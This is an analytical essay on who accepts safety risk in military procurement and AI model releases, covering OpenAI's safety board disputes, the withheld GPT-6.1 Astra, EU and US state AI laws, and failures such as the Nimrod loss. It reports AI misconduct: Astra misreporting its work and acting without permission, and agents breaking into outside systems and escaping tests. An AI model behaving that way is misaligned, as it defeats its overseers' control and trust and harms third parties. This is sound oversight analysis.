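The Meyers lasers reached Iraq around the turn of 2007. Before they arrived, as many as 50 innocent Iraqis died in checkpoint shootings over about nine months, according to a Gizmodo report that cited a Marine study. Better management could have delivered the lasers six months sooner. If the deaths were spread evenly, about 33 occurred in those six months. That is the most that earlier delivery could have prevented, because the lasers wouldn't have turned back every driver. The development command also knew that Marines might not use a laser they didn't want, and told the Inspector General that it had accepted that risk.

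The Inspector General found no evidence of criminal negligence. He blamed weak oversight at two commands but recommended no action against anyone for the delay. His only recommendation was that the Marine Corps review the purchase of the 28 unapproved lasers and discipline people if appropriate. The Marine Corps agreed to the review, though it disputed that its development command had been slow. I MEF's former deputy commander conceded that he should have stepped in to settle the argument. General James Conway, then commandant, had told Congress in 2007 that the Marine Corps had made a great effort to meet the request.

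An officer could face discipline for buying 28 lasers that never injured anyone, but nobody faced it for the months of delay in which civilians died. The purchase was easier to punish because it broke a written rule and had a date, a contract and a commander who authorized it. Nobody signed a decision to leave the checkpoints without dazzlers for another six months. That delay came from a panel chairman who wanted agreement, two staffs that each had a reasonable argument, and generals who didn't intervene.

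The Marine Corps suspended Gayl's security clearance in 2010, which he and his supporters called retaliation for his reports.

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. On paper, a model needed the board's approval before release. Three episodes between 2022 and 2023 suggest that in practice the requirement depended on whether the people responsible for requesting approval were willing to do so.

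The earliest case was in India. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users there in 2022, before the board had approved it. He said that the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout after it learned of the tests. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4 in India. It later acknowledged that some Bing users had received results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, though the board approved it later.

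Approval after the fact is a weak certificate. Users had already dealt with the model, so the board could only approve what had happened or ask Microsoft to stop. As with I MEF's purchase of the dazzlers, a powerful organization went ahead without a required safety approval. Marine Forces Central Command stopped the dazzlers within weeks, but the public record shows no consequence for Microsoft.

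The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey wrote in March 2025 that Altman had told OpenAI's directors, in the winter before GPT-4's release, that the safety board had approved three contested additions to the model. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found approval for only one. Toner has also said publicly that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. The directors could dismiss Altman as chief executive, but they depended on his account of those processes to judge when they should.

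*Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) describes the recorded deposition of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. The deposition became public in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company. Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. Hagey had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reported that the company's top lawyer denied giving that clearance.

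Murati's testimony carries some weight because she gave it under oath and was not simply an opponent of Altman. She testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). But she now runs a competing company, and it is hard to tell a false statement from a misunderstanding when the only evidence is a conversation. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about the company's change of form, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the lawyers. OpenAI also points to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in 2024 that the directors had not dismissed Altman over product safety.

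On any reading of the dispute, a spoken claim that another department had granted an exemption was nearly enough to get a model past the board. A rule that exemptions must be in writing, with a name on them, would have settled it quickly. The Air Force supplement that lets an official waive the delegation letter has the same weakness.

At the same trial, former director Shivon Zilis testified that OpenAI's board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released ChatGPT in 2022 without any communication with the board. Directors who don't know about a release can't advise on it or veto it.

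### A week to test GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, its first Preparedness Framework still barred the release of any model graded above medium risk. This rule should have given the safety team considerable power, because its grade could block the launch.

OpenAI employees told the Washington Post that July that the company had squeezed the new safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week and sent out invitations to a launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. An OpenAI representative said that the team had finished the tests, but conceded that the schedule had been tight and that there were better ways to do it. The company denied cutting corners. In August it published the GPT-4o system card, which rated the model's overall risk as medium.

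The grade may well have been correct. But a team with a week to test can catch only the faults that show up in a week, and it has to decide what to do about everything it couldn't check. If it withholds the grade, it delays a launch that the whole company is expecting, without being able to point to a definite danger. Under the Pentagon's software rule, missing work counts as a risk. OpenAI's 2023 framework had no such rule for unfinished tests, so the pressure fell on the testers.

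Advisers who lose an argument can also resign. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term control of AI, resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to products. Outsiders learn from a resignation that something is wrong, but the company loses a person who might have objected to the next release.

In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI and Altman. They alleged, among other things, that the company had cut months of safety tests to a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the death.

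### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite choice in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as the successor to the model it had started rolling out on September 3, but announced on September 28 that it would hold back the finished model because of the results of its own tests.

The model was better than its predecessor at finishing long tasks without help and gave up less often. But it was less honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. It was also more likely to go ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is a tradeoff between keeping a model within its authorization and stopping it from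 being lazy. A model that gives up at the first obstacle rarely oversteps, but training it to persist can teach it to get around obstacles that someone put there on purpose.

It is clear who raised the problem and who announced the decision, but less clear who made that decision. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that researchers flagged the behavior during testing. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain's explanation and attributes the choice to the company. Neither article names a decision-maker or mentions the board's safety committee.

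If the Preparedness Framework governed the decision, it belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. But GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on honesty and on staying within its permissions, which none of the framework's three categories covers. OpenAI may have stopped the release under a separate internal standard, in which case Jain could have made the decision or recommended it to Altman. The public can't tell which. If Jain can stop a release, OpenAI's safety staff already have something like a veto, but they have only influence if Altman made the decision because he agreed with Jain's advice.

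The decision was costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and that users were promising to switch to Anthropic. But OpenAI also had reasons not to release the model. It had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites in unintended ways, and it had paused some training. Another model that overstepped its permissions and misreported its work would have been a commercial problem as well as a safety one. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model when safety and reputation both favor doing so, but weaker evidence about what it would do if a dangerous model were also popular and well behaved.

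### Whether safety staff should have a veto

The argument for a binding veto is that advisers understand the risk best and deciders gain from going ahead, so the advisers should be able to stop them.

Jackson credits OpenAI for withholding the model, but thinks it negligent to let any private company decide whether its own product is safe enough, because having the best model on the market is worth so much. He wants regulation under which governments assess models before release, in effect certifying them from outside the company. His argument about companies is sound, but governments have incentives too: the Pentagon's acquisition officials are public servants, and they have strong reasons to deliver on time.

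Advisers have the best understanding only of the risk they measure. Dahlgren's engineers knew more than anybody in Iraq about how the LE Systems dazzler affected eyes, but they had no special knowledge of how many drivers would be shot without it. Likewise, AI testers may know how often a model helps with an attack, but not how much it would help the hospitals and software companies waiting to use it defensively. Deciding whether to accept a risk involves both the harm a system could do and the harm it could prevent, and a safety board usually has evidence only on the first.

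The main objection to a veto is that its holder doesn't bear the losses caused by delay. To see how much this matters, let *p* be the probability that a model causes a disaster, *H* the harm if it does, and *C* the loss from holding the model back. Holding it back is right when *pH* is greater than *C*. If *C* is a tenth of *H*, the right threshold is a 10 percent chance of disaster.

If a model should be released only when its chance of causing harm is below 10 percent, both the chief executive and the safety chief can get the decision wrong. A chief executive who feels all the losses from delay but only a third of the harm will release any model with a risk below 30 percent. A safety chief who feels all the harm but only a fifth of the losses from delay will block any model with a risk above 2 percent. The company therefore wrongly releases models with risks between 10 and 30 percent if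 the safety chief has no veto, and wrongly holds back models with risks between 2 and 10 percent if the safety chief has one.

Whether the safety chief's mistakes or the chief executive's do more harm depends on how dangerous the models tend to be. If the probabilities are spread evenly from zero to 30 percent, the safety chief's mistakes do about a sixth as much harm, because a small unnecessary delay does far less harm than a badly mistaken release. If nine models in ten are below 10 percent and the rest are between 10 and 30 percent, with the probabilities spread evenly within each range, the safety chief's mistakes do nearly three times as much harm. The numbers are invented, but they support a veto for the small class of models that might be very dangerous and advice for the rest. Similarly, the military requires the users' concurrence only for High and Serious risks.

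The dazzler case is not a very good warning about safety vetoes, though it is often told as one. The delay that the Inspector General criticized began only after the laser board had approved a workable device. The biggest cause of delay was that the panel chairman treated I MEF's agreement as necessary when the rules didn't require it. An informal veto like this is worse than a formal one because nobody has to use it by a deadline or give reasons.

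The other objection is that a veto lets the decider avoid responsibility for the outcome. If the safety team must approve a release, the chief executive can say after a disaster that the experts cleared it, or blame the team for lost sales if it refuses. The Marine Corps defended its handling of the dazzlers partly by arguing that I MEF had asked for a laser that the development command could not legally deliver. That was a fair answer about the LE Systems device, but it did not explain why the approved laser took so long.

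The objection is serious, but it applies to vetoes that replace the executive's decision, and a veto can instead be an added condition for release. A company could require both the safety team's certificate and the chief executive's signature. The team would answer for whether the tests were adequate and the findings accurate. The chief executive would answer for deciding that the benefits justified the risk the team had reported, and so could not use the team's approval to defend a reckless release.

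A veto also needs an override for the rare case where delay is plainly worse than the hazard. The person who wants the release shouldn't hold that override. At OpenAI, the advisory group's refusal could stand unless the board's safety committee set it aside, with written reasons, within, say, seven days. The time limit would stop the committee from delaying a release by doing nothing, and the written reasons would leave a record of who had gone ahead against advice. Altman would lose the power to overrule the group on his own, though he could still refuse a release that it had approved.

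None of this would have helped in India, where Microsoft didn't wait for the board's approval. A company controls the servers its model runs on, so it could partly solve that problem by setting them to refuse outside users until someone enters the board's approval. The servers could also log the name of anyone who bypasses the check. The safety team would also need a guaranteed minimum time for testing, because a week's work gives it little basis for refusing to approve a release. The GPT-4o team had no such guarantee.

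## Who speaks for the people exposed

Even if a company's safety team had a veto, the release decision would stay among people who work for the company. A hospital whose records a criminal steals with a model's help would have no part in it. Soldiers have little part in the decision to send them an unfinished weapon either, yet many people would find a general's acceptance of that risk easier to defend than a chief executive's. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

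1. Anyone who accepts a risk on behalf of other people needs a recognized relation to them, such as authority over them or a duty to look after them.
2. A commander has that relation to the troops and shares the cost of delay, because troops may die while a weapon is still in testing.
3. A chief executive has no such relation to the public.

On this argument, a commander may accept a risk on behalf of others where a company may not. The argument is mostly right about companies, but it is too generous to commanders and leaves out what the law can do.

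### What justifies a risk to somebody else

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the premise that people have a moral right not to be exposed to risk by others. The right is "prima facie", meaning that strong enough reasons can override it. Everyday life often requires overriding it, since anyone who drives a car endangers strangers a little. Hansson concludes that exposing a person to risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

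Hansson rejects the alternative of adding up the expected gains and losses. Suppose that a new model gives a city hospital and a rural clinic each an extra one-in-1,000 chance per year of a ransomware attack costing $10 million, an expected loss of $10,000 each. The hospital's engineers use the model to find flaws in their own network, which saves $50,000 a year. The clinic has nobody who could do that. Together, the two have an expected gain of $30,000 a year, so the sum favors release. On Hansson's view, the clinic still has a complaint, because it carries a risk for the hospital's benefit. The company could answer the complaint by protecting the clinic's network for free.

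*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, describes how theories that base morality on a social contract would also judge risky actions by whether everyone involved consents. Requiring actual consent would let any one person block a new road or a new drug. With hypothetical consent, somebody has to judge what reasonable people would agree to, and it is usually the person who wants to go ahead. Hansson's later book, *The Ethics of Risk*, discusses consent in a chapter on moral excuses.

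None of this gives a numerical answer, and Steigleder observes in *Risk and Rights* that attempts to work out which risks respect people's rights are still only sketches. But Hansson's view changes what we can demand of a decision-maker, who doesn't need a personal bond with everyone exposed as long as the arrangement as a whole treats those people fairly and gives them some influence over it.

### The commander and the troops

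American soldiers are volunteers, so they have agreed to dangerous work in general, but not to a particular launcher with a rack that may drop on them. Hansson (2013), in *Risk*, treats it as an ethical question whether a person's consent justifies exposing them to risk at all. A soldier's consent is especially weak because a soldier who distrusts the equipment can't resign that afternoon, as a crane operator could, and commits an offense by walking off the job.

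The fact that the same people face danger whichever way the decision goes supports the commander better than consent does. In the launcher example, the crews who worked under the racks without latches were also among the people the launchers protected from drones. That comes close to meeting Hansson's standard, but only while the drone threat lasts. If the Army later sends the same launchers to a training base in Texas, the crews there will face the risk from the faulty racks without needing the protection.

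The commander's stake in avoiding delay is mainly a matter of duty. Central Command has its headquarters in Tampa, Florida, so its commander is at a fairly safe distance from the Middle East but must answer for deaths there. Having to explain those deaths gives the commander a reason to weigh them.

But the commander seldom makes the decision, which in an urgent program belongs to the milestone decision authority. If whoever accepts the risk should have standing to speak for the people exposed, the rapid procedure at Special Operations Command has the best justification, because the requesting commander accepts the risk there. Ordinary programs come next, since the user representative has a real say over the more serious risks. The standard urgent process has the weakest justification, although it is where people are most likely to appeal to the commander's authority.

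Civilians near a weapon have no one to speak for them in decisions about fielding it. Iraqi drivers at the Marines' checkpoints risked an eye injury if the Marines had an approved laser and being shot if they did not. Two Marine staffs and an acquisition office argued over which laser to buy. The drivers probably had more to gain from a quick decision than anyone, but no one in the dispute had the job of pressing their case. Commanders have legal duties to take precautions for civilians, but those duties do not make them the civilians' representatives.

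The strongest part of the case for the commander is that an elected government stands behind the decision. The president can relieve a general, Congress can cut a program or call a hearing, and soldiers and their families can vote. The dazzler delay did eventually lead to an inspector general's report. But Iraqi drivers had no vote. Elections give a commander some standing to speak for American citizens, including the troops, and much less to speak for the people who live where the weapon is used.

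### The chief executive and the public

Users of an AI model agree to terms of service that few read and nobody negotiates, but unlike a soldier, a user who dislikes the terms can leave. The company also publishes some of what it knows about the model's faults.

The people most at risk from misuse may never have used the product. The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported on two cases in July 2026 in which the victims weren't customers. Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, days after OpenAI disclosed its own agents' attack. Testing exposed those companies to risk before any question of release came up.

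Delay hurts a chief executive through lost sales and a weaker position against competitors. It also hurts some of the public, such as hospitals that could have used the model for defense. But the executive doesn't answer to the hospitals for that loss, or for an attack on them. OpenAI's nonprofit committee and Anthropic's Trust exist partly to look after wider interests, though the public did not choose their members and can't remove them.

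This problem may not be special to AI. Carmakers put pedestrians at risk, and drug companies put children who find the pills at risk, without having any relation to them. We let both sell their products because legislators and regulators set safety standards, officials can order a recall, and injured people can sue. These rules, made by the public's representatives, do for strangers some of what a chain of command does for troops. A chief executive acting alone lacks standing to accept a risk for the public, but a company acting under such rules may have enough. How much standing AI companies have therefore depends on what the law requires of them, which in late 2026 varied a good deal from place to place.

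### The European Code's acceptance step

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to deal with "systemic risks", large-scale harms such as chemical or biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are legally binding. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it and Meta did not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter.

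Under that chapter, a company makes a formal risk acceptance in four steps:

1. It writes down its criteria for an acceptable risk, including tiers of capability and a safety margin.
2. It assesses the model and its safeguards against those criteria.
3. It decides whether to go on developing, selling or using the model, and goes ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable.
4. It sends a report to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models. The report justifies the decision, describes how the company made it, and gives foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

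The company must also divide responsibility for systemic risk. A board committee or similar body oversees how the risk is managed. The executives who run the research or products that create the risk are responsible for managing it. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and internal or outside auditors check that the system works.

The Code comes closer than any other AI rule to the Pentagon's instruction on who accepts which risk. It requires a record of how the company decided, and OpenAI's public documents on Astra had no such record. But the company chooses its own criteria, so an acceptable risk is again largely whatever the decision-maker accepts. The Code also assigns roles instead of naming people, and the company doesn't have to tell the public who holds them.

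### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported. The EU can also bar a company from the European market, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). A release doesn't need the AI Office's approval first, so the Commission, like OpenAI's safety committee, has to intervene to stop one. But the Commission has the advantage of being outside the company and answering indirectly to elected governments and a parliament.

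The European Commission has so far used the mildest of its powers under the EU AI Act, the formal request for information. It sent the first requests in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market.

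On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their models' break-ins. Commission officials had said in July that both companies briefed them before going public. But in November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A regulator that depends on companies to report their incidents can hardly know more than the companies' own monitoring detects.

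In early December the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only the information requests.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question because the Act exempts some research and the break-ins happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If that interpretation does not hold, the strongest AI law in force would not protect the people who had no dealings with the companies.

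Virkkunen says a company should not put a system on the market if it says that system is very dangerous, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. OpenAI did roughly that with Astra, but argued that its safeguards made the release acceptable. The Commission would need its own evidence to overrule that argument. The signatories of an open letter, summarized by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they urge the EU to build the capacity to check. They have a point, because the power to withdraw a model is of little use to regulators who can't tell when to use it.

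### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws for companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the state has already opened its registration portal, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit in November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its requirements for published frameworks and outside audits start in 2028. A December 2025 federal order told agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, so some of this could still change.

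California, New York and Illinois require a company to publish its safety framework and, no later than the release of a new model, a report on that model. The company must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. It must also send each state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. New York requires these summaries every three months, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), while California and Illinois let the company set another reasonable schedule.

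The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to follow its own framework, which the company could previously have broken without legal consequences. The attorney general can enforce this requirement. The company can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Illinois also closed part of the gap that marginal risk creates. The Act excludes the risk from information that people can already find in similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't exclude a risk on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot would give the same answer.

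None of these laws requires a company to name the person who approves a release. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, which describes the version of the New York law that legislators agreed on in December 2025, lists a duty to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but those people need not be the ones who accept the risk. From 2028, Illinois's auditors must assess whether a company has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its controls. That assessment would be useful for a company whose documents refer to "leadership". The only signature required by the Act's section on frameworks and audits is the lead auditor's.

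The audit has decent protections. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use plus five years. But the company chooses the auditor, and may forbid note-taking and the removal of materials. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no equivalent audit. The audit checks compliance once a year, so a company could release a model and replace it before any auditor reviewed the decision to release it.

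None of the three laws lets an outsider stop a release on safety grounds. California's legislators dropped both a "kill switch" and third-party audits from earlier proposals, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law relies on disclosure, reporting and registration. The governor is still studying kill switches. In Illinois, from 2027, a large developer may not deploy a frontier model unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee, but an alarming risk assessment doesn't block deployment.

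New York and Illinois let any member of the public report a suspected incident, which gives the people exposed some voice. But under Illinois's definitions, a model that escapes its developer's control counts as a critical incident mainly when somebody dies or is injured. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived the developer to get around its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The clinic whose database was stolen could file a report, but the law might not cover the theft.

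The clinic couldn't sue under the Act either. Amendments made clear that the bill creates no path for private lawsuits, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, so an elected official answers for enforcing these rules, much as an elected government answers for a commander's decisions. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that such an official may act. But the new laws mostly penalize companies for failing to publish, report or tell the truth, and the fines are small. Illinois and New York can fine a company at most $3 million for a repeated violation. Under the EU's limit of 3 percent of turnover, a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million.

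The California Legislature acknowledged the limits of disclosure in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), writing that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee this work. The accord also states that it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reprints much of the text.

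The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It makes the board committee accountable but does not identify who decides on a release, and it gives neither the committee nor the auditor explicit power to stop one. The companies pick their own auditors, and the government sets no common method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the question is fair.

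The accord may still do some good. A company that had no independent board safety committee has now publicly promised to create one, and a director on that committee would find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. But the public has no part in choosing the directors and no right to see the reports they receive.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it name who decides on release? | What record does it require? | Can an outsider stop a release? |
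|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Enforceable since August 2; the Commission has only sent questions | Roles, which the company fills | Acceptance criteria and a report to the AI Office | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Published framework, release reports, incident reports, regular risk summaries for the state | No |
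| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027; registration open | No | As in California, with a shorter deadline for incident reports | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | No, though auditors assess the authority of senior staff | As in California, plus a yearly audit report | Only for a missing filing or fee |
| White House accord | Signed September 29; voluntary | No, but a board committee oversees controls | Reports to that committee | No |

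### A concurrence on the public's behalf

None of these arrangements gives the public a formal right to agree or refuse before the risk begins, as the user representative does for troops. Legislators could create such a right for the few models that a company rates at its highest level of danger. An official who answers to the people exposed would have a fixed time to agree or refuse, and the chief executive would still sign and be responsible for the release.

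A public representative would ask who bears the remaining risk and what they get for it, while a certifier judges whether the safety tests are sound. The representative could make agreement depend on, for example, free protection for clinics that can't defend themselves. Officials know less about the models than the companies do, and companies would object on those grounds, but user representatives also know less about a launcher than its engineers and still have a say.

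The US government has the beginnings of such a process. In June 2026 Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But the same administration wants American companies to win the AI race, so if its representative spoke for the public, that person would be under pressure to agree to releases. An official who reported to Congress, or a state attorney general, would be freer to refuse. The European Commission could fill this role for Europeans. A clinic in Nairobi would still have no representative, because its patients don't vote in American or European elections.

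## How accountability gets lost

A public representative could approve or reject a decision only if somebody had put it forward, and in some of the worst military cases and the AI incidents of 2026, nobody had. The danger continued because no office was responsible for raising it, because each party trusted a check that another had made, because an old risk never came up for decision again, or because the harm came before the rules required anyone to decide.

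### Patrol vehicles in Iraq

British troops in Iraq faced roadside bombs by the end of April 2003, about a month after the invasion. In September the Ministry of Defence (MOD) decided to send them 180 Snatch Land Rovers, lightly armored patrol vehicles that the Army already used in Northern Ireland. No better vehicle was available quickly, and the Iraq Inquiry (2016), the public inquiry into the war, found the decision "fully justifiable" as a stopgap.

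The Inquiry criticized what followed much more strongly. The Snatch had already reached the end of its planned service life, and its chassis couldn't carry much more armor. In May 2004 insurgents began using bombs designed to pierce armor. Yet the MOD did not produce an urgent requirement for a medium-weight protected vehicle for Iraq until July 2006.

Once someone raised an urgent request, the Permanent Joint Headquarters was responsible for it until someone signed it off. But any user could raise a request, so there was "no single individual or team accountable" if nobody did. The MOD told the Inquiry that there was "no simple answer" to the question of who was primarily responsible for spotting gaps.

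Officials held workshops in 2003 and wrote a strategy in October 2004, but there was still no one to define the need from the user's side. In July 2005 an approvals board agreed to upgrade the remaining Snatches while warning that it had seen no analysis to support a way forward. Then the Defence Secretary, Des Browne, ordered a review, and on July 5, 2006 the procurement minister, Lord Drayson, asked the Chief of Joint Operations whether troops needed a better-protected vehicle. The general said yes two days later and produced the written requirement on July 19. The requirement took two weeks once a minister had put the question to one officer who had to reply. The first four Mastiffs, a British version of the American Cougar, reached Iraq by the end of December. The US Army had been using the Cougar since 2004.

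At least 37 British soldiers died in Snatch vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to The Courier. Fielding the Mastiff earlier would not have saved all of them, because it was too big for some patrols and commanders still called the Snatch "mission critical" in 2008.

The delay has other possible explanations. The Inquiry found no evidence that money was a direct barrier, but it thought that the Army's leaders may have been protecting the budget for a future family of vehicles, and that many people expected to leave Iraq soon. Both would make a new vehicle unwelcome. The same system delivered equipment that people in the MOD wanted, such as electronic devices to counter the bombs. Having nobody responsible for a question therefore matters most when the question is unwelcome, because nobody has to raise it against their colleagues' wishes.

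For the first four years of the Iraq operation, the MOD had no clear policy on how much risk to its troops was acceptable or who managed it. The MOD told the Iraq Inquiry that the Chief of Joint Operations was accountable for understanding and reducing that risk, but it could not find any force protection policy from before November 2007. It therefore couldn't produce a document from the worst years that gave him the duty.

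The American urgent process would have done a little better, since it makes one combatant commander rank a region's needs. But it also begins with a request. An official must sign to field a launcher with a faulty rack but not to leave troops in a vehicle that no longer protects them.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Haddon-Cave (2017) recounted that fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, had led the independent review of the loss.

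British regulations had required military aircraft to have a safety case since September 2002. This document is meant to identify anything that could destroy the aircraft and show that the risk is under control. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the review's summary, which lists who prepared the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases between 2001 and 2005. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defense research company, was the independent adviser.

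Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) traces how the fire hazard went uncorrected and calls the safety work "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems handed over its work with more than 40 percent of the hazards still open and about 30 percent unclassified, and the hot pipe was among them. The project team then classed that hazard as tolerable, and QinetiQ endorsed BAE's work without properly checking it.

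Each party had a reason to rely on the others. The project team had paid the company that knew the aircraft best, BAE could expect its customer to finish the open items, and the adviser's endorsement reassured them both. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the MOD accepted the work with little review or challenge. Many of those involved also assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. According to the review, the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

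Three checks provide much less protection than they seem to if the later ones rely on the first. Suppose each organization would miss a deadly hazard one time in ten. If all three check independently, a hazard gets past them once in 1,000 times. If the second and third trust the first, it gets past once in ten, though the file still contains three endorsements. The same problem arises whenever an outside evaluator of an AI model works mainly from the company's own test results.

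BAE replied that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be right about the exact source of the fuel, but it is a weak defense of the safety case, because the people who prepared it had missed or misjudged the hazard, whatever started this fire.

The review also criticized ten people by name, in the MOD and both companies. So an investigator could work out who had done what, but only through a public inquiry, three years after the crash. While the aircraft was flying, none of the three organizations acted as though it was responsible for dealing with the hazard.

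### The Osprey's old risks

The V-22 Osprey, used by the Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy, takes off like a helicopter and then flies like an airplane. Since 2022, 20 service members have died in four Osprey crashes. Two reviews of the aircraft came out on December 12, 2025, one by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a watchdog that works for Congress, and the other by Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which houses the joint office in charge of the Osprey.

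Both reviews counted 28 unresolved risks, though the two lists are not necessarily the same.

| | GAO | NAVAIR |
|---|---|---|
| What it counted | Serious and Medium risks specific to the Osprey | Risks with a possible Catastrophic outcome |
| Unresolved in 2025 | 28 | 28 |
| Age | Median about 9 years; 17 of them between 6 and 14 years | Average over 10 years, against 6 for other Navy aircraft |
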